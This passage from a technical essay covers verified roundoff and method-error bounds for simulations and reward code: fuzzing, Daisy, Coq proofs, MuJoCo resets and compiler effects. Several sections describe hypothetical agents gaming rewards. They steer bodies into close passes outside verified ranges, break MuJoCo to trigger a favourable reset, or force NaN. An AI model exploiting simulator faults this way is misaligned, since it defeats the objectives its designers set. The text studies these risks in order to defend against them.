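The more serious problem is a range that is too narrow. The table gives the average width of the recorded ranges for four kernels:

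| Kernel | Random inputs | AFLGo | Guided random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum, first kernel | 14.8 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| nbody, velocity | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| nbody, gravity | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 8.5 × 10³ | 8.9 × 10⁶ |
| linpack | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 4.4 × 10³ | 2.1 × 10²⁶⁹ |

For most kernels the methods roughly agree, as they do for the pendulum, and the ranges may well be close to the true ones. For the N-body program, a modest amount of guidance made the ranges hundreds of times wider. Even then, the guided fuzzer's widths varied by about twice their average over five runs, so the ranges had not settled.

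Lohar and colleagues suspect that a few unusual inputs cause these huge ranges. Rosetta Code's sample run suggests that such inputs bring two bodies very close together. At step 16, the lightest body is 0.088 from the heaviest, and in the next step its speed jumps from 0.28 to 1.53. Real gravity would slow the body as it moved away. But the program uses a time step of 1, so it applies the strong pull once, and by the next step the body is too far away for gravity to slow it much. This is method error, and it grows quickly as the distance shrinks. At a distance of 10⁻⁵, the acceleration would be 10⁸. The probability that a random point in a unit cube is that close to a given body is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

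### When an agent supplies the inputs

A fuzzer may need very many runs to hit such a point, but an agent can steer toward it. Suppose an agent controls the thrust of the lightest body and is rewarded for speed. The body gains more speed from close passes than from its engine, so training would favour close passes and push the kernel's inputs outside the recorded range, where the proof no longer applies.

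Random inputs are an especially poor guide when the agent acts at every step, unlike in the study, where the program received all its inputs at the start. If a fuzzer chose 1,000 pushes of +1 or −1 at random, they would mostly cancel and the total would typically be about 30 in either direction, whereas an agent that always pushed the same way would reach 1,000.

Guided fuzzing is a better test because it, too, searches for extremes. But it looks for wide ranges on a limited budget, while training optimizes reward and may run far longer. Recording the kernel's inputs during training, instead of fuzzing beforehand, would give the right distribution for the agent so far, but not for the agent after the next update.

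### Enforcing the range

The program can remove this weakness by enforcing the range, as Feldt's simulator could have done for the brake pressure. If it rejects any out-of-range input just before the kernel, the condition holds for every agent and Daisy's result for that kernel is unconditional. The fuzzer's ranges then only help the programmer choose limits that ordinary runs rarely reach.

But the test has to suit the formula. Limiting each coordinate separately would not protect the gravity kernel, because two bodies can meet inside the limits. Moving stray bodies back to the nearest permitted position could even cause collisions. If two bodies left the permitted region past the same corner, the program would put both on that corner, and the next step would produce NaN.

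A better test checks the differences between the two positions, *dx*, *dy* and *dz*. Suppose the program calls the kernel only if the absolute values of all three are at most 2 and at least one is 0.1 or more. The distance is then at least 0.1 and its cube at least 0.001. With *G*·*m* = 0.01, even plain interval arithmetic bounds each component of the acceleration by 0.01 × 2/0.001 = 20, though the true limit is 1. The permitted differences form six overlapping boxes, one for each direction along an axis in which the bodies can be at least 0.1 apart. Daisy could check the kernel on each box if the kernel took the differences as its inputs. The test also fails if any difference is NaN.

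The program also needs a rule for pairs that fail the test, and an agent could learn to exploit that rule, just as it could exploit NASA's warnings about unstable tests. Astrophysicists often avoid the need for separate cases by adding a small constant to the squared distance. If the constant is 0.0001, the exact formula gives an acceleration of at most 38.5. The constant prevents division by zero but changes the physics of close passes, and an agent may still benefit from seeking out an acceleration of 38.5.

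### Finding safe ranges from the result

Lohar and colleagues also considered working backwards from the accuracy a kernel needs to the inputs for which it achieves that accuracy, but they knew of no tool that could do this. Krämer, Blatter and colleagues then built one on top of Daisy in *Inferring Interval-Valued Floating-Point Preconditions* (2022). The user gives a search area and either an error bound or a range for the result, and the tool looks for boxes of inputs that guarantee that bound or range.

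One of the two methods repeatedly halves the search area along each input in turn. In each of the smallest boxes, it runs the function on 16 random inputs, in double precision and again with 128 bits, and marks the box as bad if any error is too large. Daisy then tries to prove the error bound for the largest boxes that contain no bad ones, and moves on to smaller boxes where it fails. The samples only save time, because Daisy proves the bound for every box in the answer. The other method trains a decision tree on the samples to suggest boxes.

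The first method can produce thousands of small boxes, too many to test quickly at run time, so a further step replaces them with a few large ones that cover most of the same area. Krämer and colleagues tried this on a formula from materials science, the scalar triple product of three vectors, which gives the volume of the parallelepiped they span. Each of the nine inputs was between −1,337 and 1,337, and the error had to be at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. After about 13 minutes the tool had 4,608 boxes that covered 67% of the search area. In another two minutes it reduced them to two boxes that covered 34%.

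They then wrote a version that tests whether the inputs are in one of the two boxes. If they are, it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic; otherwise, it uses exact fractions. For 100,000 random inputs, this version took 10.77 seconds, compared with 17.13 seconds for exact fractions throughout. This fallback suits a reward function whose only problem is rounding, since the agent gets an accurate enough reward either way. It would not help when two bodies collide, because exact arithmetic can't divide by zero either.

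The method depends on a reasonable search area. Krämer and colleagues tested it on 99 formulas without conditionals. When the search area had 100 times the volume of each formula's usual input range, the tool nearly always found some safe boxes. When every input could be anywhere between −10⁸ and 10⁸, each version of the search failed on more than half of the formulas, finding no box that met the error bound. For the N-body program's velocity kernel, guided fuzzing recorded input ranges about half as wide as the range from −10⁸ to 10⁸.

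## Machine-checked proofs of two physics simulations

The roundoff bounds described so far leave out method error, the difference between the result a numerical scheme would give in exact arithmetic and the true solution of the physical equation. Two teams have bounded both errors together for complete C simulations, one of a vibrating string and one of a mass on a spring. Both teams worked mainly in Coq, the proof assistant that also checks Gappa's proofs.

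### A vibrating string

If *p* is the displacement of a string at position *x* and time *t*, and waves travel along it at speed *c*, the wave equation is

∂²*p*/∂*t*² = *c*² ∂²*p*/∂*x*²

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, verified a C program of a few tens of lines that solves this equation in double precision for a string with fixed ends. The program divides the string into points Δ*x* apart and time into steps of Δ*t*. It computes the displacement of point *i* at step *k* + 1 from the two previous steps:

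*p*(*i*, *k*+1) = 2*p*(*i*, *k*) − *p*(*i*, *k*−1) + *a*·(*p*(*i*+1, *k*) − 2*p*(*i*, *k*) + *p*(*i*−1, *k*))

Here *a* is (*c*Δ*t*/Δ*x*)². The bracket is positive when a point lies below the average of its two neighbours, so the string pulls the point up. The ratio *c*Δ*t*/Δ*x* has to stay below 1, so a wave never travels further than one grid interval per step.

The main theorem holds for any sufficiently fine grid that meets this condition:

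total error ≤ *C*₁(Δ*x*² + Δ*t*²) + *C*₂/Δ*t*²

The first term bounds the method error and the second bounds the roundoff error. Halving both steps divides the first term by four but multiplies the second by four, so refining the grid eventually makes the bound worse. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011), an earlier paper on the same proof, calculates the bound for a string that starts with a hump of height 1. The smallest bound is about 0.02, which by the formula takes roughly half a million time steps. The actual error was about a million times smaller, mainly because the constants in the bound are much larger than necessary.

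The proof also shows that the program terminates, stays inside its arrays and raises no floating-point exception.

### Why the string's rounding errors stay small

Each new displacement has a rounding error of at most 78 × 2⁻⁵², or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Bounding how these errors add up is harder. Rosa's loop formula keeps only the sizes of effects, so it would treat the term −*p*(*i*, *k*−1) as if it had a plus sign. I calculated by hand that this makes the error bound grow by a factor of about 2.4 per step. Boldo and colleagues describe a similar naive bound, proportional to 2^*k* × 2⁻⁵³, which is as large as the wave after about 50 steps.

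They got a much better bound by keeping the signs. The argument is easiest to follow on an endless string:

1. The scheme only adds values and multiplies them by constants, so each rounding error spreads independently of the others, like a small wave of its own.
2. Suppose that every point has an error of 1 at one step and none before. All neighbours have the same error, so the bracket contributes nothing. The next error is 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, then 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, then 4.
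3. A positive error at one point never has a negative effect at another. Errors that all have the same sign are therefore the worst case, and an error of size 1 can't grow faster than in step 2.
4. New errors arise at every step, so the total after *k* steps is at most 1 + 2 + … + (*k* + 1) times the largest single error.

This gives a roundoff bound of 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2) after *k* steps, or 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 steps. To handle the fixed ends, the proof extends the string past each end with a mirror image of opposite sign.

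Step 3 is much harder to prove than it looks. Manuel Kauers and Veronika Pillwein found a proof that uses a theorem about Jacobi polynomials, a family of functions that Coq's libraries didn't cover. Boldo and colleagues judged that formalizing it would take far too much work, so they stated this step as an axiom in Coq. Everything else about the roundoff bound is machine-checked. Boldo and colleagues say the bound would be about four times as large without the fact about signs.

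The limit of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ holds only while all displacements are between −2 and 2. With Rosa, such a range was an unproved assumption, but here the proof establishes it. The true displacement is assumed to be at most 1 in absolute value, and the computed one differs from it only by the method error and the roundoff error. As long as these errors add up to less than 1, the next step also stays in range.

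### What the string proof cost

Boldo and colleagues annotated the C code with comments that state what each part should compute. Frama-C and related tools turned the annotated program into 149 statements to prove. Automatic provers, including Gappa, proved 117 of them, and the researchers proved the other 32 in Coq. The annotations are three times as long as the program, and the Coq files have over 16,000 lines, nearly half of them generated automatically. Checking everything takes about half an hour. The work took several person-months, an effort the researchers call "huge, if not frightening", and they don't plan to repeat it for other equations chosen at random.

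The formal proof exposed a gap in the usual textbook argument. Textbooks bound the method error by a constant times Δ*x*² + Δ*t*², but often leave unclear whether one constant works for the whole string or each point needs its own. If each point needs its own, the constants could grow without limit on an infinitely long string, leaving no overall bound. The team encountered this problem in *Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (2010), which covers only the method error.

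The theorem applies only when the true solution is smooth enough for a fourth-order Taylor approximation, so it doesn't cover a string plucked into a sharp corner.

### A mass on a spring

Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, chose a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator. With suitable units, the position *q* and momentum *p* of a mass on a spring follow

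d*q*/d*t* = *p*, d*p*/d*t* = −*q*

Their C program, about 20 lines long, uses the leapfrog scheme, which is also common in larger simulations. With a time step *h*, it computes

*q*′ = *q* + *hp* − (*h*²/2)*q*

*p*′ = *p* − (*h*/2)(*q* + *q*′)

The program works in single precision. It starts at *q* = 1 and *p* = 0 and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32, which is almost five swings. By the theorem, the final pair (*q*, *p*) is within 0.0308 of the true one, measured as a distance in the plane.

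The proof has three layers, all inside Coq:

- The C program performs exactly the floating-point operations of a short mathematical model. Kellison and Appel proved this with the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a system for reasoning about C code. It took 47 lines of proof.
- The floating-point model stays close to the same model in real arithmetic. VCFloat, a roundoff analyzer that works inside Coq, did most of this for a single step.
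- The real-arithmetic model stays close to the solution of the differential equation. This part uses Coquelicot, a Coq library for calculus.

These layers would let a programmer rewrite the C code for speed without redoing the numerical analysis, provided the new code performs the same operations. VST also comes with a proof that its reasoning is correct for a formal definition of C. Frama-C has no such proof, so the string program's users must trust more software.

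The oscillator theorem is much narrower than the string theorem in that it describes only a single run. The C code fixes the starting point, time step and number of steps, and anyone could check the result against the known solution, cos *t*. Kellison and Appel say that the oscillator is of no practical interest on its own and that they chose it to demonstrate the method.

### A step that is almost a rotation

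In one step, the method error is at most *h*³, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the roundoff error is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The total error then depends on how later steps change these errors.

For this loop, Rosa's formula gives a growth factor of about 1.031 per step. After 1,000 steps, the roundoff bound would be about 65 million, although the position never goes much above 1. The bound is so large because of an ignored minus sign, as with Rosa's pendulum.

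Kellison and Appel instead treated *q* and *p* as the coordinates of a point and measured the length of the error. The true motion carries the point around a circle, which leaves all lengths unchanged. A leapfrog step is almost a rotation, and they proved that it stretches an error by a factor of at most 1.000003815. Over 1,000 steps this comes to less than 0.4%, so the errors do little more than add up:

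- method error: 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,002 ≈ 0.0306
- roundoff error: 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,002 ≈ 0.00014

The small remaining stretch comes only from measuring errors with a circle, *p*² + *q*². If we use the slightly flattened ellipse *p*² + (1 − *h*²/4)*q*² instead, a leapfrog step in exact arithmetic doesn't stretch errors at all.

VCFloat needs limits on *q* and *p* before it can bound the rounding error, but those limits depend on how much rounding error has built up. Kellison and Appel also used the length to set these limits. They chose ±1.0041, slightly more than the stretch and the rounding could produce together, then proved step by step that the values never leave this range.

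### Which error is larger

The method error bound is about 220 times the roundoff bound, so a tool that bounds only roundoff would account for less than half a percent of the total error bound. Some of the simulated creatures in Lehman and colleagues' collection exploited method error.

With a shorter time step, the simulation needs more steps to cover the same time, so the roundoff error grows. The method error of each step shrinks with *h*³, so its total still falls with *h*². The first row of this table is the proven result. The other rows are estimates from the same formula, assuming the rounding error per step stays at 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. That assumption is reasonable because most of the rounding error comes from adding small changes to numbers near 1.

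| Time step | Steps | Method error bound | Roundoff bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1,000 | 0.0306 | 0.00014 | 0.0308 |
| 1/64 | 2,000 | 0.0076 | 0.00028 | 0.0079 |
| 1/128 | 4,000 | 0.0019 | 0.00056 | 0.0025 |
| 1/256 | 8,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| 1/512 | 16,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 |

In single precision, steps shorter than about 1/256 make the guaranteed accuracy worse. In double precision, the roundoff bound at a step of 1/32 would be around 3 × 10⁻¹³, so method error would dominate at any time step a simulator is likely to use.

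Both bounds are pessimistic. Solving the leapfrog equations by hand shows that the simulated mass swings too fast by one part in 24,576. After 1,000 steps, this puts it about 0.0013 from the true state, while the proven limit is 0.0306.

### Tools and proofs since then

Kellison and Appel wrote in 2022 that adapting their proof to another equation or scheme would take substantial effort. Most later work makes parts of such proofs easier.

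VCFloat2, a new version of VCFloat, proves roundoff bounds for formulas with much less help. Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, demonstrate it on a leapfrog update for a spring whose rest position is 3:

*x* + *h*·(*v* + (*h*/2)·(3 − *x*))

The position *x* is between 2 and 4, the speed *v* is between −2 and 2, *h* is 1/32, and the arithmetic is in single precision. The subtraction is exact because 3 and *x* are always within a factor of two of each other. Multiplying by *h* or *h*/2 is also exact, apart from a negligible error near zero, because both are powers of two. Only the two additions round noticeably, with a combined error of at most about (4 + 2/32 + 2/32)*u*, or 2.46 × 10⁻⁷. VCFloat2 proves a bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The user has to mark the subtraction as exact, and Coq then checks this. VCFloat2 also accepts functions such as sine if the user supplies an error bound for them.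 According to Rocq Prover's *package coq-vcfloat* (2025), version 2.4 came out in November 2025, so the tool is still maintained.

Appel and Kellison list two projects in linear algebra that build on VCFloat2's libraries. LAProof contains accuracy proofs for basic matrix and vector operations, along with a verified C program that multiplies a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector. The other project contains proofs of correctness, accuracy and convergence for the Jacobi method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly solving each equation for one variable, using the values of the others from the previous pass.

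Two papers from 2025 also address rounding error in such building blocks. *Mechanizing Olver’s Error Arithmetic* (Fan, Kellison and Pollard, 2025) gives machine-checked proofs of the basic properties of relative precision, the error measure that NumFuzz uses. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) introduces Bean, a language whose types bound backward error. Backward error is the smallest change to the inputs that would make exact arithmetic produce the computed answer. A small backward error means a small error in the answer, unless the problem is very sensitive to its inputs.

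Validated solvers, an older alternative to proving a bound in advance, use interval arithmetic to compute a guaranteed error bound while the simulation runs. Kellison and Appel note that this can be too slow for practical use, whereas their proof adds nothing to the running time.

### Contact and friction

Robot simulators depend on contact and friction, but neither of the two simulations includes them, and none of the VCFloat2 projects that Appel and Kellison list do either. The Jacobi proof comes closest, because many simulators also compute contact forces by repeated passes over a set of equations. But a floor can only push a foot, so a contact solver must also keep each contact force from becoming negative. Friction adds a limit that depends on the contact force. A convergence proof for plain linear equations doesn't cover these conditions.

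The equations of motion can also be an obstacle. Kellison and Appel say their error analysis extends to other systems if the rate of change is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the rate by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A rigid impact breaks this condition. If a ball hits the floor at 3 m/s and rebounds at the same speed, but the simulated ball lands one step late, its velocity is off by 6 m/s during that step, however small the error in its position was. Simple dry friction also breaks it, because the force reverses as soon as the direction of sliding does.

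Simulators often replace rigid contact with a stiff spring, which restores the condition but makes the multiple very large. For a contact spring that would vibrate about 16 times a second, a bound based only on that multiple can grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, in one second of contact. Kellison and Appel avoided this growth because their spring acted the whole time, so every step was nearly the same rotation. A walking robot's feet keep making and breaking contact, and the equations change each time.

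## MuJoCo and Python reward code: what the tools can read

MuJoCo, a physics engine written mainly in C, is one of the most popular simulators for robots with contact and friction. Gymnasium, a Python library of reinforcement-learning tasks, includes a family of robot tasks that run on MuJoCo. The reward in such a task is usually a few lines of Python, and none of the tools described so far accept Python code.

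### From engine state to reward

In HalfCheetah, one of these tasks, a flat two-legged robot with six motors earns reward for running forward and pays a small cost for using its motors. Condensed, the code is:

```python
x_before = data.qpos[0]
do_simulation(action, 5)      # five engine steps of 0.01 s
x_after = data.qpos[0]
velocity = (x_after - x_before) / 0.05
reward = velocity - 0.1 * np.sum(np.square(action))
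```

Here `qpos` is the engine's array of positions, and `np` is NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. If the agent supplies its six motor commands in single precision, the type the task declares, one reward is computed as follows:

| Step | Language | Precision | Library calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine advances five time steps | C | double | square root, sine, cosine and others |
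| Python reads the two positions | Python, through a C++ layer | double | none |
| Velocity | Python with NumPy numbers | double | none |
| Sum of squared commands | NumPy's compiled C code | single | `square`, `sum` |
| Cost, 0.1 times that sum | Python with NumPy numbers | single or double | none |
| Reward | Python with NumPy numbers | double | none |

The precision of the cost depends on the installed version of NumPy. Version 1 multiplies the Python constant 0.1 by a single-precision number in double precision, and version 2 does it in single precision. At full power the two costs differ by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is harmless. But a roundoff analyzer needs the correct precision as an input, and the source code doesn't specify it.

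For commands between −1 and 1, a hand calculation gives a bound of 3.8*u* on the roundoff error in the cost, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision. The squares and the sum contribute 2.6*u*, and the multiplication by 0.1 contributes the rest. MuJoCo can clamp commands to their permitted range inside the engine, but the Python code keeps the original array. A command of 1,000 would therefore enter the cost formula unchanged, and the bound would not apply.

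### MuJoCo's checks and its automatic reset

MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, prints the code of its main function, `mj_step`. Each call does four things:

1. It checks all positions and velocities.
2. It computes the forces and the resulting accelerations.
3. It checks the accelerations.
4. It updates the velocities and positions.

If any checked value is invalid or too large (the source code sets the limit at 10¹⁰), MuJoCo resets the simulation. The reset returns the robot to its reference posture and sets the rest of the state to zero, including the velocities, the motor commands and the clock. MuJoCo logs a warning and the program continues. The reset is on by default, but MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists a flag that turns it off.

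MuJoCo's header file also sets the engine's smallest permitted denominator at 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing a number at the upper limit by this denominator gives 10²⁵, which is well within the range of even single precision.

These checks do much of what the section on Astrée recommended for simulators, since each time step starts with values in a known range and no NaN. But the reward code doesn't account for the reset. If the simulation breaks down when the cheetah is 30 m ahead of its starting point, the next position is close to 0, so the code computes a velocity of about −30/0.05 = −600 m/s and subtracts 600 from the total reward. This cancels what the cheetah earned for covering the 30 m. A cheetah 30 m behind the start would gain 600, but it would already have lost that amount by running backward.

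This balance depends on the formula, and a small change upsets it. Training code often limits each reward to a range such as ±10. The leading robot would then lose only 10 points in a reset, and a robot that had fallen on its back could get a fresh upright start for the same loss if it found a way to break the simulation. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide, lists large joint forces, long time steps and severe collisions between a robot's own parts among the usual causes of MuJoCo's warning. An agent has some control over the forces and the collisions.

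A reset also returns the clock to zero. The simplest simulation loop in MuJoCo's documentation runs until the clock reaches 10 seconds, so it would never end if a controller broke the simulation every nine seconds. Gymnasium normally limits the number of calls instead, and a reset doesn't affect that count. Checking the clock is also an easy way to detect a reset, because it should advance by 0.05 s between two rewards.

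Turning the reset off lets NaN reach the reward. mjlab, a framework for training robots on MuJoCo, has a debugging aid for such cases, which is off by default. According to mjlab's *NaN Guard*, the aid keeps the last 100 simulation states and saves them when a NaN or infinity appears.

### Ranges for the reward code

The reward could overflow only if the positions were far beyond MuJoCo's limit of ±10¹⁰ m. Within that limit, the velocity stays within ±4 × 10¹¹ m/s, which does not overflow even in single precision. The same range is much less useful for bounding roundoff error. A hand calculation gives a bound of around 10⁻⁴ m/s in double precision and tens of thousands of metres per second in single precision. Limiting the track to ±1,000 m makes both bounds ten million times smaller.

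This argument has a gap because the reward code reads the position after the last update, which MuJoCo doesn't check until the next call. The earlier checks limit the velocity and acceleration, so the position should not move far in 0.01 s. But according to MuJoCo's reference, the engine's one-step integrators modify the equations for damping, so the change in velocity doesn't match the acceleration that the engine checked. The simplest fix is to test `x_after` in the Python code.

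It would be better to prove a realistic range for the whole engine. Astrée accepts C and C++, and MuJoCo has one feature that suits it, since the engine requests all its memory before the simulation starts. Other features don't:

- The engine takes one large block of memory and divides it into arrays whose sizes depend on the robot model. It can't know the number of contacts in advance, so it stores them in a separate area that it fills anew at each step.
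- It chooses collision functions from a table of pointers, which users can change.
- By default, the contact solver can make up to 100 passes, each with up to 50 steps of a search along a line. It usually stops after two or three passes, but the analysis can't rely on that.

In the N-body study, Astrée could not bound the inputs to the gravity formula in a 108-line program. Specialists might adapt Astrée to MuJoCo, as they did to flight software, but this would be a research project.

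### Input languages and hand translation

The reward code is small enough for the kernel analyzers, but it is written in Python, which they don't accept. The table lists the freely available tools from the GitHub survey by Gilot and colleagues, plus Astrée and Fluctuat.

| Tool | Input | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Astrée | C, C++ | no exceptions |
| Fluctuat | C, Ada | roundoff bound |
| Daisy | subset of Scala | roundoff bound |
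| PRECiSA | PVS | roundoff bound |
| FPTaylor | its own format | roundoff bound |
| Gappa | its own format | bounds on values and errors |
| Frama-C | C | proof of a specification, with limited help for rounding from Gappa |
| Stainless | subset of Scala | proof of a specification |
| KeY | subset of Java | proof of a specification |

Someone therefore has to translate the reward by hand, and the proof then applies to the translation. For the cheetah, a translator would replace `np.sum` with five additions and choose a precision for each operation. A mistake in either step could make the bound false for the original code without any warning.

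NaN is a greater danger, because similar functions handle it differently. If a reward contains the penalty `max(0, force - limit)` and the force is NaN, Python returns 0, because its built-in `max` keeps the first argument unless a later one is greater. With the arguments in the other order, it returns NaN. Scala's `math.max` and NumPy's `maximum` return NaN in both orders, while C's `fmax` returns 0 in both. A natural translation into Scala would therefore pass the NaN on to the result, where a check could catch it, whereas the Python original would drop the penalty, as Feldt's simulator did.

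Division has a similar problem. When *x* is zero, the same expression, `1/x`, stops the program with a Python exception if *x* is an ordinary Python number, but returns infinity with a warning if *x* came from NumPy.

A translator can run both versions on millions of random inputs and compare the results bit by bit, as the Stainless team did for its mathematical library. This would probably expose a wrong constant or precision in a five-line function, but it would expose the difference in `max` only if the inputs included NaN. For their spring, Kellison and Appel instead proved that the C program matched the model they analyzed. The same kind of proof for the cheetah would require a formal definition of Python and of the parts of NumPy that the reward uses.

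Even extracting C code without translating it takes effort. Gilot and colleagues drew 200 C functions from their survey and tried to turn each into a file that compiles on its own. The extraction failed for 46 of them because of conditional compilation (code that depends on compiler settings) or circular dependencies between files. They also removed duplicates, one empty function, and functions that needed external or platform-specific libraries, which left 59. The work took several weeks. Frama-C could generate statements to prove for 54 of the 59, and the other five used complex numbers. They don't report how many of the generated statements a prover could establish.

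### What 10 million functions look like

The survey shows how much ordinary code uses features these tools do not support. Gilot and colleagues drew random GitHub project numbers and collected data on 11.9 million projects. They removed projects that were smaller than 50 kB, had been active for less than two months or had no main programming language, which left 1.2 million. About 38% of these contained code in a language with declared types, such as C or Java.

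They then searched these files for words such as `double`, `sin` and `NaN`, removed duplicate files, and extracted 9,945,253 functions in six languages. In a random sample of 385 functions, 96% contained floating-point code. The percentages below are shares of each language's floating-point functions.

| Language | Functions | With a loop | With a conditional | With a function call | With an elementary function |
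|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.18 million | 22% | 44% | 76% | 6% |
| Java | 2.57 million | 20% | 37% | 73% | 4.6% |
| C | 1.17 million | 36% | 57% | 84% | 10% |
| C# | 1.01 million | 15% | 42% | 73% | 5.7% |
| TypeScript | 0.72 million | 15% | 44% | 83% | 1.6% |
| Go | 0.29 million | 29% | 63% | 85% | 3.4% |

Depending on the language, 69% to 87% of the functions with a loop also have a conditional, compared with only 27% of those in the benchmark suite FPBench. A loop, a conditional and a call occur together in 26% of the C functions but in 1.5% of FPBench's. Elementary functions are more common in FPBench, where they appear in 38% of the 131 functions. Gilot and colleagues think these differences arose because researchers chose the benchmarks from programs their tools could already analyze.

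The survey concludes that tools should concentrate on many small functions that call each other and branch. This probably holds for reward code too, but the survey didn't cover Python, so it can't confirm this. The cheetah's reward is unusual in mixing single and double precision. In the five languages where a function can name more than one precision, only 2.7% to 8.5% of the surveyed functions do.

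### Analyzers closer to Python and tensors

MOPSA comes closest to analyzing such code directly. Like Astrée, it is a static analyzer based on abstract interpretation, and it accepts C and Python. In *A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions* (2021), Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné extended it to Python programs that call C code. MOPSA follows calls from one language into the other, so nobody has to write stubs for the C functions. They found that one in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries contains C code.

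MOPSA checks for run-time errors in C and Python code and at the boundary between them, but it doesn't compute roundoff bounds. The 2021 paper reports that it analyzed tests for real libraries with a few thousand lines of C and Python in a few minutes. NumPy is far larger, and MuJoCo's Python layer is written in C++, so analyzing the cheetah's reward would need stubs for both.

Two other tools analyze neural networks, which are relevant because some rewards are the output of a network. A network is a graph of operations on tensors, and it can produce NaN if, for example, a logarithm receives zero. DEBAR, from *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020), computes ranges for these operations. Storing an interval for every element would take too long, so DEBAR divides each tensor into blocks and keeps one interval per block. It also tracks linear relations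 between tensors, which prevents some false alarms. On real networks it gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct, and took 2.6 to 135 seconds per network.

RANUM, from *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li and colleagues, 2023), follows the same approach. It also tries to construct inputs and weights that trigger each suspected fault, to separate real faults from false alarms. It then suggests a fix, such as limiting the range of an operation's input. In tests on 63 networks, its fixes were at least as good as the developers' own in 37 of 40 cases. Both tools look for NaN and infinity but don't bound roundoff error.

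### Asking a language model

Language models can read Python directly, so a programmer might ask one to find the numerical faults. Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, tested 17 models on 90 C functions of 10 to 30 lines. In each of 1,130 cases, the models received a function with specific inputs and had to name which of six types of error would occur.

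They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes missed errors and false alarms equally. A model that finds 90 of 100 errors and raises 10 false alarms scores 0.9. The best models scored above 0.9 overall. The average score across all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow (results too close to zero for full precision) and 0.61 for cancellation. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so current ones may do better.

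The reference answers came from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a running program, and were sometimes wrong where a model's answer was right. One of the best models gave a different answer from FPChecker in 86 cases and was correct in 28 of them. For instance, FPChecker had missed invalid arguments to library functions such as `log`.

A model that scores 0.9 can help find faults, but it doesn't guarantee soundness, so Taldir and colleagues describe the models as a complement to formal methods. The test was also easier than an analyzer's task, because the models judged given inputs instead of a whole range. Running the program on those inputs with a NaN check would settle most cases. A model is more useful for picking out suspicious lines in a large program or suggesting inputs for a programmer to run.

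### The arithmetic that the machine performs

Even if the translation is faultless, the analysis still depends on the compiler and processor keeping every operation as written, as it does with Astrée and Gappa. Compilers can violate this assumption by reordering or merging operations to make programs faster.

In *BMOA*, Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes matter. They compiled six small single-precision C programs with different settings and compared the results with those from a strict setting that keeps the operations as written. They deliberately chose difficult inputs, with large cancellations or a mix of huge and tiny numbers. The settings changed the result in 20 of 63 combinations of program, input and setting. In 16 of those 20, the new result was closer to the exact one.

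| Setting | Changed results | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-math (a bundle of relaxed rules) | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Reordering of operations | 8 of 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Fused multiply-add | 3 of 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Four other settings | 0 of 36 | 0 | 0 |

For one sum whose exact answer was 1,952, the strict program returned 61 and the reordered one returned 992. These counts are weak evidence of how often ordinary programs change, because Jiang and colleagues chose inputs that would expose differences. They also used only one ARM computer and two versions of one compiler, with no graphics processor.

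A roundoff bound based on the standard model still holds for a fused multiply-add, which rounds *ab* + *c* only once. Skipping the product's rounding is the same as setting its error variable in FPTaylor's formula to 0, a value the bound already covers.

Proofs that a program raises no exceptions are more fragile. Suppose a program computes √(*L*² − *x*²), the height of a leg of length *L* whose foot is a horizontal distance *x* from the hip. If *x* never exceeds *L*, the rounded *L*² is never less than the rounded *x*², so the square root is always valid. Now suppose *L* = *x* = 1.36 and results are rounded to three significant digits. The exact square, 1.8496, rounds to 1.85. With separate operations, the difference is 1.85 − 1.85 = 0. A fused operation can compute *L*² exactly and subtract the rounded *x*², which gives 1.8496 − 1.85 = −0.0004, so the square root is NaN. The same happens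 in binary for some lengths, and an agent that straightens its leg would make *x* equal *L*.

Fast-math can also remove the program's checks for NaN. One of its settings lets the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. Programs commonly test for NaN by checking whether a number differs from itself, which is true only of NaN, so the compiler may treat the test as always false and delete it. This setting was among those that changed nothing in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, so comparing ordinary results might not reveal the problem.

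### Summation order and reduced precision on graphics processors

Graphics processors add long lists in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the library version or the timing of a run. For a sum of 1,000 rewards between −1 and 1, the bound of about 500,000*u* from the section on Daisy holds for every order, because adding the numbers one at a time is the worst case. An analyst who doesn't know the order can therefore use that bound. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on, gives a smaller bound of about 10,000*u*, which in single precision is 0.0006 instead of 0.03.

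The order has a bigger effect on the simulation itself. According to MuJoCo's documentation, many physical systems magnify small differences exponentially. If a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows by 10% per time step, it reaches 1 in fewer than 400 steps, which is under four seconds for the cheetah. Two machines can therefore produce entirely different runs from the same starting state. A roundoff bound on the reward formula still holds for each state in either run, but a bound on the final position would be useless.

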